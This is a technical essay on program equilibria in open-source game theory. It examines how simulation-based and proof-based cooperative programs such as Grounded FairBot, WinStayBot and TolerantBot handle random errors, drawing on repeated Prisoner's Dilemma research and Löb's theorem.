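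Cooper and colleagues found a way to run many simulations without this explosion. Their program draws a random depth, then controls the random numbers that each simulated program receives so that the simulated program draws a smaller depth. The total is still huge because the same simulations recur in different branches, and with a small ε the expected running time is infinite. If the program stores each result and reuses it, the expected running time becomes finite. But if a computer makes a mistake, the wrong result would be reused in every branch that needs it.

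Another option is to skip the chain. In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan said the long back-and-forth seemed a little wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could analyse the two programs before running them. A chain between two Grounded FairBots consists of a C at the bottom followed by steps that pass it on unchanged, so the compiler could return C immediately. They were discussing speed, but the shortcut would also remove the copying steps where errors occur. It works only if the compiler can recognise the opponent or prove enough about it, so the program would no longer rely on simulation alone.

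A program can also run a test that takes fewer steps. TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, needs at most two nested simulations against Grounded FairBot. If ε is 10% and each copy is wrong 1% of the time, it defects against Grounded FairBot only 1.9% of the time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers the same program under another name and shows how to beat it. An opponent can cooperate with programs that ignore their opponents and defect against the rest. It passes the test by cooperating with CooperateBot, then defects against TitForTatBot and gets a payoff of 3. Any test against a program as simple as CooperateBot has this weakness, because the opponent can recognise the test. Grounded FairBot avoids it by simulating the actual match, which is also why its chains of simulations are long.

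The post's second attempt inspects the opponent's code instead of running it, so there is no chain of simulations in which errors could build up. The program takes a copy of the opponent's code, replaces every simulation of the inspecting program with the answer C, and checks whether the edited code can still defect. Grounded FairBot passes because it either cooperates at once or returns the result of the simulation, which is now C.

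But two of these inspecting programs defect against each other. Neither simulates its opponent, so the inspection has nothing to replace, and neither can predict the other's move. The inspection also approves BudgetBot, because the edited version has nothing slow left to run. In the real match BudgetBot may still run out of time and defect, in which case the inspecting program cooperates anyway. The test shows that the opponent would cooperate if it predicted cooperation, but not that it will predict correctly.

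### NicerBot and accurate predictions

Scott Garrabrant's *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* observes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, though for a different reason than in the result above. NicerBot estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with a probability ε higher, up to a maximum of 1. It makes no prediction errors because its estimates come from a reflective oracle, an idealised device that gives correct probabilities for the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the device themselves.

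Its problem is that it adds ε where Grounded FairBot mixes. If Bob's program cooperates with probability 1 − ε, NicerBot adds ε and cooperates with certainty. Bob then gets 3 − (1 − ε) = 2 + ε, which is more than the 2 he would get from full cooperation. So Bob gains by cooperating slightly less than NicerBot does. Against a Grounded FairBot that makes copying errors and has an ε below the critical level, he gains by cooperating slightly more. (Some writers use the name NicerBot for a version that mixes, which is an equilibrium with itself under the same condition as Grounded FairBot.)

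The added ε helps when predictions are wrong in a known way. Suppose random copying errors make an opponent who cooperates with probability p appear to cooperate with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. A fully cooperative opponent then appears to cooperate with probability 1 − η. If ε equals η, NicerBot's addition exactly makes up the difference. Two NicerBots then cooperate fully, and neither player can gain by cooperating less, because the other program would reduce its own cooperation almost as much. With η and ε both at 1%, two NicerBots each get a payoff of 2, while two Grounded FairBots defect a third of the time.

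The correction has to be exact. If ε is larger than η, Bob can again cooperate slightly less without consequence. If ε is half of η, two NicerBots cooperate only 75% of the time. A simulating program also could not easily use the method, because one simulation produces only a single move. Estimating a probability takes many simulations, which brings back the problem of multiplying calls.

Garrabrant's own proposal replaces NicerBot with a program that needs only one sample. Each player receives a string of Cs and Ds that gives a prediction of the opponent's move, then the opponent's prediction of the player's move, and so on. ProbabilisticFairBot returns C if the string is empty, which has probability zero, and otherwise copies the first letter. It cooperates with itself with probability 1 and never cooperates more often than its opponent. A second program, ProbabilisticPrudentBot, reads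 further along the string and exploits CooperateBot while still cooperating with itself and with ProbabilisticFairBot.

ProbabilisticFairBot is close to the limit of Grounded FairBot as ε goes to zero. Garrabrant works out what two players do by picking one at random to start with an empty prediction, having each respond in turn to the earlier moves, and taking the long-run frequencies of the resulting strings. When both players are ProbabilisticFairBots, the first move is C and so is every move after it. This assumes that predictions are accurate. If each copied move were wrong with probability η, the first C would gradually lose its influence on later moves, and the programs would cooperate only half the time, however small η was.

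Garrabrant describes the framework as a first attempt and asks how realistic it is. A commenter on the post doubted that real agents would have an oracle. Without one, they would have to work out for themselves how both players behave in the limit of an endless exchange. The commenter also described how a player could cheat by submitting a program that acts like ProbabilisticFairBot when the string is finite but defects when it is infinite. The predictions come from finite strings, so they show cooperation, but the string in the real match is infinite, so the program defects. The commenter thought that players would need proofs about each other to rule this out, and that they might as well use those proofs to cooperate directly.

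## Can strategies from noisy repeated games repair the damage?

When Grounded FairBot miscopies a simulated C as a D, every later run in the chain copies the D. Tit for tat has the same weakness in repeated games. Researchers have studied this weakness since the 1980s and found several corrections. Programs can use these corrections, but most of them require more information than Grounded FairBot has, and some work only if all the simulations agree on which mistakes happened.

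### Why a chain of simulations resembles a repeated game

If two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game continues after each round with probability 1 − ε, it lasts 1/ε rounds on average, as does a chain of simulations. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real run to the last. Oesterheld used this correspondence to turn strategies for repeated games into programs, and proved that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. For example, tit for tat loses to an unconditional defector only in the first round, and the corresponding program, Grounded FairBot, loses to DefectBot only when it cooperates without simulating.

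Players in a repeated game receive a payoff every round, while players in a program game receive one only for the real move. This difference does not affect incentives. The players reach round t with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and round t is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. The expected payoff from the last round is therefore ε times the expected total from all rounds, so any change in strategy that raises one also raises the other.

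### Why tit for tat cannot correct a mistake

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and so on until another accident stops them. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) call this a vendetta in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.

The retaliation is not even in the players' interest. Suppose Alice has just defected by accident and both players will follow tit for tat afterward. If Bob retaliates, his payoffs run 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. If he ignores the accident, he gets 2 every round. By retaliating he gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, so he should ignore the accident whenever the game continues with probability above 1/3, which means whenever ε is below 2/3. But the threat of retaliation deters deliberate defection only if ε is at most 2/3. The threat is therefore both effective and worth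 carrying out only when ε is exactly 2/3, the same value that Grounded FairBot's critical ε approaches as copying errors become rare.

Selten and Peter Hammerstein criticised the logic of tit for tat in 1984 because it is not a best reply to itself once mistakes are possible. In *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kalai, Samet and Stanford worked out exactly when two tit-for-tat players would both want to follow the strategy after every possible history. They found that the answer is sensitive to how much the players value the future, and that all nontrivial equilibria of this reactive kind share this sensitivity. In their view, this appears to rule out such equilibria as reasonable solutions.

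Mistakes can also help cooperation. Without them, tit for tat ties with unconditional cooperation, just as FairBot ties with CooperateBot, because the difference between them never shows in play. With mistakes, every history sometimes occurs, so if a strategy is the strict best reply to itself after every history, no other strategy does as well against it. Robert Boyd used this idea in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) to show that a modified tit for tat can be evolutionarily stable. Unconditional defection can be too, so mistakes alone do not select cooperation. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* likewise finds that mistakes can stabilise some conditional cooperators, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high compared with its cost.

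### How much should a player forgive?

The simplest correction is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects. Per Molander proposed it in 1985, and Nowak and Sigmund studied it in 1992. In a long game, the highest probability of forgiveness that still deters defection is the smaller of

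1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used here, both expressions equal 2/3. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 that many tournaments use, the limit is 1/3.

At a forgiveness probability of 2/3, a defection gains the opponent 1 now and makes cooperation in the next round less likely by 1/3, which costs 3 × 1/3 = 1. The opponent is therefore indifferent. Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies with this property equalizers and give a recipe for them. First choose the average payoff π that every opponent will get, which here can be anything between 0 and 2, and a small enough positive number a. The player then cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round:

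| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − (R − π)a |
| Player cooperated, opponent defected | 1 − (T − π)a |
| Player defected, opponent cooperated | (π − S)a |
| Both defected | (π − P)a |

With π = 2 and a = 1/3, the player always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and cooperates two thirds of the time after the opponent defects, which is generous tit for tat. Boerlijst and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria between equalizers are weak. Neither player has a reason to switch strategy or to keep the current one, and if both switch, they will probably no longer be in equilibrium.

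A program doesn't need a separate probability of forgiveness. If Grounded FairBot also forgave a simulated defection with probability g, it would behave exactly as it would with a higher ε of 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − g), but it would need more simulations. Players of a repeated game need a separate setting for forgiveness because they cannot choose how long the game lasts, whereas ε in Grounded FairBot determines both how long the chain of simulations runs and how likely the program is to forgive.

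Randomness may be unavoidable in a chain like Grounded FairBot's, where Alice's and Bob's programs take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares simultaneous and alternating repeated games between players who remember only the last round and sometimes make mistakes. In the alternating game, every stable cooperative strategy must randomize after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable. In the simultaneous game, a deterministic rule called win-stay, lose-shift (or Pavlov) is evolutionarily stable if cooperation is valuable enough and errors are rare enough. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

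### Giving programs a longer memory

Filan noticed in his interview with Oesterheld that Grounded FairBot cannot play win-stay, lose-shift. The rule depends on both players' last moves, but Grounded FairBot simulates only the opponent. If it simulated both players, the simulation calls could multiply without end.

Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving both programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program looks for the first number below ε, and its position in the list is the round that the program is playing. To find out what happened in an earlier round, the program deletes numbers from the front of the list and runs both programs on what remains. Win-stay, lose-shift then becomes a short program:

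```
WinStayBot(X, list):
    if the first number in the list is below ε: return C
    delete the first number
    run X and WinStayBot against each other on the remaining list
    if their moves are the same: return C
    else: return D
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.52, 0.31, 0.74, 0.06. The fourth number is the first below 0.1, so the real run is round 4. With one number deleted, the programs play round 3, and with three deleted, they play round 1 and cooperate immediately. Both players' programs use the same list, so they get the same round number and the same history of earlier rounds.

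Programs of this kind can use the whole simulated history. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a suitable ε, these programs can reach any combination of payoffs possible in the game that gives every player strictly more than the punishment payoff. This result nearly matches Tennenholtz's folk theorem, but it doesn't require programs to compare their texts.

### Two ways to recover from a slip

Win-stay, lose-shift became well known when Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *Nature* that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. Suppose two WinStayBots play each other, and Alice's program defects by mistake in round 2. The moves differ, so both programs defect in round 3. Their moves now match, so both cooperate in round 4.

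As with Grounded FairBot, suppose that a program makes the wrong move with probability η whenever it responds to a simulation. For now, suppose also that a slip belongs to the shared history, so that anyone who runs Alice's program for round 2 gets the same wrong move. A bug that only certain numbers in the list trigger would behave like this. The two players' moves in a round then differ with probability 2η(1 − η), whatever happened before, and from the third round on each program defects with probability

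η + 2η(1 − η)(1 − 2η),

or about 3η. One η comes from the program's own slips, and the rest from the round of mutual defection that follows a slip by either player. Grounded FairBot's defection rate, by contrast, is about η/ε when η is much smaller than ε.

WinStayBot also deters deliberate defection, though not over as wide a range. A player who defects once gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round, if there is one. Cooperation is therefore the best reply if 2(1 − ε) ≥ 1, which means that ε is at most 1/2. With slips, the condition becomes

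(1 − ε)(1 − 2η)² ≥ 1/2.

If η is 1%, WinStayBot is a best reply to itself for any ε below 48%. CooperateBot does worse because it keeps cooperating during the round of punishment. So unlike Grounded FairBot, WinStayBot does not need one exact value of ε.

In 1986 Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit for tat, the modified version that Boyd later studied. Boerlijst and colleagues explain it in terms of good and bad standing. The strategy cooperates unless provoked, and a player is provoked when they are in good standing and their opponent is not. A player is in good standing after cooperating or after defecting when provoked, and in bad standing after any other defection.

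If Alice defects by mistake, she loses her good standing. In the next round, Bob defects and Alice accepts the punishment by cooperating, after which both are in good standing again. A program can follow this rule by working out both players' standing from the simulated history. A player who defects deliberately gains 1 but then gets −1 instead of 2 in the next round, so the program deters defection as long as ε is below 2/3. Each player strictly prefers to follow the rule after every history, so it remains an equilibrium when mistakes are sufficiently rare.

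The two rules divide the loss from a mistake very differently. Under contrite tit for tat, Alice gets 3 and then −1, and Bob gets −1 and then 3, so each loses 2 compared with two rounds of cooperation. Under win-stay, lose-shift, Alice gets 3 and then 0, and Bob gets −1 and then 0, so Alice loses only 1 from her own mistake while Bob loses 5.

The table compares the two with Grounded FairBot. The first three columns assume that η is 1%, and the last two assume no slips.

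| | Defects against its own copy, ε = 10% | Defects against its own copy, ε = 1% | Defects against CooperateBot, ε = 10% | Payoff against DefectBot, ε = 10% | Highest ε that deters defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded FairBot | 7.6% | 33.2% | 0.9% | −0.10 | 2/3 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% | −0.10 | 2/3 |
| WinStayBot | 2.5% | 2.9% | 7.6% | −0.53 | 1/2 |

WinStayBot cooperates too much with DefectBot and exploits CooperateBot, though it was not designed to. Against DefectBot, it cooperates in every odd-numbered round, because each round of mutual defection makes it try cooperation again. Against CooperateBot, one accidental defection makes the two moves differ, so WinStayBot keeps defecting until another accident returns it to cooperation. Contrite tit for tat returns to cooperation with CooperateBot immediately and loses very little to DefectBot, so it is the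 better model of a generous conditional cooperator.

*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a newer strategy, TFT-ATFT, which plays tit for tat until it defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, then switches to doing the reverse of the opponent's last move. If Alice defects by mistake against Bob, who uses the same strategy, both defect in the next round, Alice cooperates while Bob defects in the round after that, and then both cooperate. By our calculation, each player loses 4, twice as much as with contrite tit for tat. However, the strategy requires memory of only the last two rounds and does not expose its player to exploitation.

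All these corrections work best between copies. If WinStayBot plays a tit-for-tat program that uses the same list of random numbers, a slip starts a three-round cycle in which one defects, then both, then the other. The cycle repeats until another slip happens to end it. Contrite tit for tat does a little better against tit for tat because it repairs its own slips, but if tit for tat slips, the two start retaliating in turn. Tit-for-tat players who want to recover from mistakes therefore have to agree on a method, a milder version of the CliqueBots' problem of agreeing on a text.

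### What if the mistakes are not shared?

A faulty computer does not make the same mistake every time it runs the same program. Suppose that the random numbers are still shared but that every simulated run slips independently. WinStayBot then becomes less reliable than Grounded FairBot. It runs two programs for the previous round, and if either one returns the wrong move, the moves differ and WinStayBot defects. If dₜ is the probability of defecting in round t, then

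dₜ₊₁ = η + (1 − 2η) · 2dₜ(1 − dₜ).

The probability of defecting, dₜ, roughly doubles each round while it is small. With η at 1%, it is 1% in round 2, 6.6% in round 4, 23% in round 6, 46% in round 8 and about 50% after that. If ε is 10%, WinStayBot defects 29% of the time overall, compared with 7.6% for Grounded FairBot.

Storing the results of simulations prevents this. A program that computes each past move once and reuses the result has a single consistent history, including any mistakes, and win-stay, lose-shift can correct mistakes within that history. Storage spreads a wrong result to every branch of the simulation, but here that helps because it makes the branches agree. With storage, WinStayBot's defection rate returns to 2.5%.

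Alice's and Bob's stored histories can still differ. If a slip occurs only in Alice's history, her program defects while Bob's cooperates. This makes the outcome of a single match less predictable but does not change the players' average payoffs, which here depend only on how often each player cooperates.

Research on repeated games gives another reason to worry about unshared mistakes. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look for equilibria that hold at every sufficiently high discount factor. They find that if each player observes the other's moves through independent private errors, then in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma the only such equilibrium is to play the one-shot equilibrium every round, which means mutual defection. For programs, the counterpart is an equilibrium that holds for every sufficiently small ε. Grounded FairBot does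 not meet this condition, since copying errors leave it in equilibrium with itself at only one value of ε. The paper's result does not cover WinStayBots with stored histories, because each program responds to a history that contains no disagreement.

Contrite tit for tat also fails under private errors, because it does not recover after misperceiving a defection. Boerlijst and colleagues constructed a variant of Pavlov, Prudent Pavlov, that recovers from errors of both perception and execution. But in their model the players misread moves that really took place, so later moves can bring them back into agreement. Two programs that simulate separately have no real history of moves that could do this.

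In other games, the lack of shared random numbers does change what programs can achieve. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10 pieces. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer, but a lawyer restrains a defector only if two pirates hire one, and then everyone gets 9.

With shared random numbers, the other two pirates can predict a defection in the same circumstances and hire lawyers together, so the defector gets 9 instead of 10. Without them, suppose that the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the other two detects this in simulation with a probability of at most 3/4, and independently of the other. They both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate's average is

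(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75,

which is better than cooperating. If the other two punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers, so the folk theorem fails.

It survives when payoffs are additively separable, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. A punishment then works equally well whether or not the others punish at the same time. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are not additively separable, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

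### How people respond to noisy moves

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle such mistakes. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard for 18 sessions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Participants learned when it had reversed their own move. They also saw their partner's actual move, but not whether it had been reversed. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

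When the partner gained only 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated 32% of the time. In the other treatments, which had cooperative equilibria, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

The participants were much more lenient than people in games without errors. In the treatments with cooperative equilibria, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. The difference in forgiveness was smaller. After cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18% to 33% of rounds, compared with 6% to 28% without errors.

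Few participants used tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections, and many of them later returned to cooperation. An estimated 65% of participants used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% in the games without errors. But no strategy accounted for more than 30% of participants in any treatment, and a substantial number always defected, even where this earned little.

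In the experiment, win-stay, lose-shift was an equilibrium only when cooperating gave the partner 8 points, four times what the cooperator gave up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating gives the other player only three times what the cooperator gives up. At the experiment's error and continuation rates, (1 − ε)(1 − 2η)² is 0.492, so win-stay, lose-shift would narrowly fail to deter defection.

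A lenient strategy also won a computer tournament with random shocks. Ioannou recounts that tit for tat came only eighth of 13 strategies in this 1991 tournament by Bendor, Kramer and Stout. The winner, Nice-And-Forgiving, cooperated as long as its opponent's rate of cooperation stayed above a threshold, and after retaliating it returned to full cooperation before its opponent did.

Leniency is riskier for a program whose source code is open. Suppose a program defects only after two defections in a row. An opponent that reads this rule can defect in every odd-numbered round without triggering punishment. If ε is 10%, the real round is odd-numbered 53% of the time, so the opponent averages 2.53 instead of 2. Two such programs are therefore not in equilibrium, although the same rule did well among people who could only guess at their partner's strategy.

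### Judging the opponent from the whole record

A player can also infer the opponent's type from the moves observed so far. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues built an agent that does this, called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It counts its own payoff in full and weights the other player's payoff by the probability that the other player shares its values. This probability starts at one half, and the other half is divided among other types, such as selfish players and unconditional altruists.

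With the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the agent cooperates when it puts this probability above 1/3. Suppose that the only other types are selfish players and altruists, and that 1% of moves are slips. If the opponent defects in the first round, the probability falls to about 2% and the agent stops cooperating. If the opponent cooperates once and then defects without provocation, the two observations cancel out, so the probability returns to one half and the agent continues to cooperate. Whether the agent forgives a defection therefore depends on the opponent's record. The agent also distinguishes justified retaliation from selfishness, because it considers what the opponent had reason to believe about the agent.

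In evolutionary simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted fixed strategies such as tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift. It also sustained cooperation over a wider range of error rates. These fixed strategies are designed for a single game. In separate simulations with changing payoffs and numbers of players, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed with selfish players and altruists instead, and cooperation still emerged.

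A program with access to a long simulated history could make similar inferences, and a single wrong move in that history would then matter much less. But the simulated agents in this study could not read one another's code. An opponent that can read the program's inference rule can calculate how many defections will go unpunished and commit exactly that many. To prevent this, the program would have to treat such opponents as a separate type and recognise them from their behaviour or source code.

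## Can proof-based programs tolerate errors?

A program that looks for proofs has no chain of simulations in which small mistakes can build up. But FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent is certain to cooperate, so any visible chance of a mistake makes it defect. A programmer can fix this by having the program accept a proof that the opponent will very probably cooperate, but opponents can then deliberately defect with a small probability and still receive cooperation.

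### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do if they could search only for proofs up to a limited length. About 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof and defect.

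Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that they cooperate. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For any statement P, such a system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. So proving that sentence within the system is enough to establish that P is provable.

For FairBot, a proof of cooperation does make cooperation happen. Barasz and colleagues give an argument that works even if Alice and Bob have written their FairBots differently:

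1. Let A be the statement that Alice's program cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's.
2. If B has a proof, Alice's program finds it and cooperates, so A is true. If A has a proof, B is true for the same reason.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
4. The system can verify all this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".

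Both searches then succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof, and combining this with Ψ gives a proof that the programs cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. We have shown that if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is Ψ itself. So Ψ has a proof, and the programs cooperate.

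Mutual defection is also consistent with the two programs' rules. They cooperate because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. By the same theorem, programs that cooperate unless they can prove their opponent will defect end up defecting against their own copies.

The two FairBots do not need the same axioms, as long as they share enough of them to carry out the argument. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent still cooperates with an ordinary one. But the false axiom makes it exploitable. An opponent that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 always defects, yet this FairBot can "prove" that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets −1.

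### Limits on proof length

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to DupocBot, which checks only proofs of up to k characters. Two DupocBots cooperate once k is above some threshold, mainly because the proof of cooperation grows much more slowly than k. The proof has to mention k, but writing k takes only about log k symbols. The two programs can have different limits, provided both are large enough.

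If one program's limit is too small, it finds no proof and defects. The other program then cannot prove that the first cooperates, because that is false, so it defects too, whatever its own limit. Each player gets 0, as with two CliqueBots whose texts differ. Neither player gets −1, because a search that ends too early can only make DupocBot defect.

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but not how large it is. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Critch had assumed that the work the system needs to verify one of its own proofs is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which the work grows at most as the 16th power of the length, and showed that this suffices because the argument only requires verifying proofs much shorter than k. That step took about 96,000 of their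 159,000 lines.

Running time is a more practical worry. Checking every possible text in alphabetical order takes exponentially long, so a program with a deadline would probably miss it. Critch and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any search order. A DupocBot that tries the known proof of cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second against a copy of itself. This protects against timeouts only with opponents the programmer anticipated.

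### Slips that appear in the source

We can treat a program that randomizes as a deterministic program with an extra input, an infinite string of random bits. Oesterheld uses this model in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. "Bob's program cooperates" then means that it returns C for every string of bits.

FairBot defects against any program whose code shows that it could make an error, however rarely. Suppose Bob's FairBot contains a line that reverses its move if its first 50 random bits are all zero. That would happen about once in a quadrillion matches, but Alice's FairBot would defect in every match.

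If only Bob's program contains the slip, which has probability δ, Alice's FairBot always defects. Bob's program therefore finds no proof either and cooperates only when it slips, so Bob expects −δ and Alice 3δ. If the same slip came from Bob's hardware instead, both programs would still find their proofs and return C. Bob would then expect 2 + δ and Alice 2 − 3δ. With δ at 1%, Bob's expected payoff drops from 2.01 to −0.01 if he writes the fault into his program, so he has a strong incentive to leave it out.

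If every program in the library has a visible chance of error, FairBot chooses D against all of them, just like DefectBot. Two FairBots are then still in equilibrium, but both choose D.

### Accepting a proof of probable cooperation

The obvious repair is to ask for less than certainty:

```
TolerantBot(X):
    if there is a proof that X(TolerantBot) = C
       with probability at least 1 − κ: return C
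    else: return D
```

FairBot is the special case where κ is zero. (This κ is a tolerance for defection and is unrelated to the κ in the definition of proper equilibrium.) The new condition can be stated by ordinary counting, without a special logic of probability. For example, if the opponent uses only its first seven random bits, "it cooperates with probability at least 99%" means that at least 127 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings lead to C.

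Suppose two TolerantBots each contain a line that reverses the chosen move with probability δ, where δ is at most κ. Let A be the statement that Alice's program cooperates with probability at least 1 − κ, and B the same statement about Bob's. If B has a proof, Alice's program chooses C and plays it with probability 1 − δ, which is at least 1 − κ, so A is true. Likewise, if A has a proof, B is true. As in the argument for FairBot, Löb's theorem then shows that "A and B" has a proof. Both programs therefore choose C, and each player's expected payoff is 2 − 2δ.

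If δ is even slightly above κ, neither program can reach the required probability, whatever it chooses. A and B are then false, both searches fail, and each player's expected payoff is only 2δ. With κ at 1%, a slip rate of 1% gives each player 1.98, but a slip rate of 1.1% gives each about 0.02. A programmer therefore has to set κ above any slip rate that a well-meaning opponent might have.

Critch and colleagues published a program similar to TolerantBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. They prove that two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random numbers are independent. For q = 99%, these values are 98% and 98.01%.

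Both programs still require a proof, but only of a statement about a probability. Löb's theorem no longer applies if programs act on strong belief instead of proof. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains that someone can be confident that their belief about P is accurate while thinking P very unlikely. So believing "if I believe P, then P is true" does not lead to believing P, and the argument for cooperation fails. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* tentatively proposes a fix based on a result by James Payor that is similar to Löb's theorem. Programs that use Payor's condition cooperate if they can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would lead everyone to cooperate.

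### What the tolerance gives away

An opponent can use up the tolerance on purpose. Suppose Alice's TolerantBot never slips, and Bob submits a program that defects deliberately with probability κ. Alice's program finds its proof and always cooperates, so Bob expects

3 − (1 − κ) = 2 + κ,

while Alice expects 3(1 − κ) − 1 = 2 − 3κ. With κ at 1%, Bob gets 2.01 and Alice 1.97.

If both programs slip with probability δ, Bob can gain κ − δ by deliberately defecting just often enough to raise his total probability of defecting to κ. So if the library includes programs that deliberately defect some of the time, two TolerantBots are in equilibrium only if δ = κ. As δ shrinks to zero with κ fixed, the gain from deviating approaches κ, so the pair fails the natural counterpart of Selten's test.

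Critch and colleagues' program does not have this problem, because it defects as often as it allows its partner to defect. A partner that cooperates with probability p ≥ q gets 3q − p, which is highest when p = q. The two programs are in equilibrium, and each player gets 2q. But they defect by design, whereas TolerantBot would defect only by accident, and both players would be better off without these deliberate defections.

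TolerantBot is slightly exploitable, but only by opponents that cooperate nearly all the time. Leaving aside its own slips, it gets at least 2 − 3κ whenever it cooperates and at least 0 whenever it defects. Grounded FairBot, by comparison, loses ε on average to DefectBot.

A program could deter deliberate defection altogether by responding in proportion to it. Suppose the program finds the highest r for which it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least r, and reduces its own probability of cooperating by s(1 − r). An opponent that defects one percentage point more often gains 0.01 but loses about 0.03s, so defecting lowers its payoff if s is above roughly one third.

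Unfortunately, the program then responds to accidents too, and the other program responds to that response. If two copies slip with probability δ and x is each one's total probability of defecting, then

x = δ + (1 − 2δ)sx, so x = δ / (1 − (1 − 2δ)s).

With δ at 1%, x is about 1.5% if s is one third, and 14.5% if s is 95%. Two Grounded FairBots with an ε of 5% and the same fault in their source also defect 14.5% of the time, because each likewise passes on 95% of the other's shortfall. So replacing simulations with proofs does not alone stop mistakes from building up. TolerantBot stops them by ignoring every shortfall up to κ, which also lets opponents exploit it.

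### Proofs against simulations

Löb's theorem also explains why FairBot cooperates with Grounded FairBot, as Oesterheld shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. If there is a proof that Grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. Grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates unconditionally or copies FairBot's move. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that Grounded FairBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates.

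FairBot can prove that Grounded FairBot plays C even though Grounded FairBot randomizes, because both branches of Grounded FairBot's program lead to C. Randomness in the source code blocks the proof only if some random outcome leads to D.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot would defect against it. Oesterheld relaxes the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, a θ of 95% works, but with a θ of 96%, PrudentBot always defects and Grounded FairBot cooperates only 5% of the time. Oesterheld still requires the opponent to be certain to cooperate with PrudentBot itself.

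With these adjustments, any two of FairBot, PrudentBot, Grounded FairBot and CIMCIC are in equilibrium and cooperate if ε is at most 2/3. CIMCIC, from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Players who choose different programs from these four can therefore still cooperate, whereas CliqueBot defects against all four.

The result assumes that the programs do not slip, but we can extend it using TolerantBot. Suppose TolerantBot plays Grounded FairBot with an ε of 5%, and both programs' sources contain a 1% slip. If TolerantBot chooses C, it plays D 1% of the time. Grounded FairBot copies this in 95% of runs and then may slip itself, so it defects with probability

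0.01 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 1.9%.

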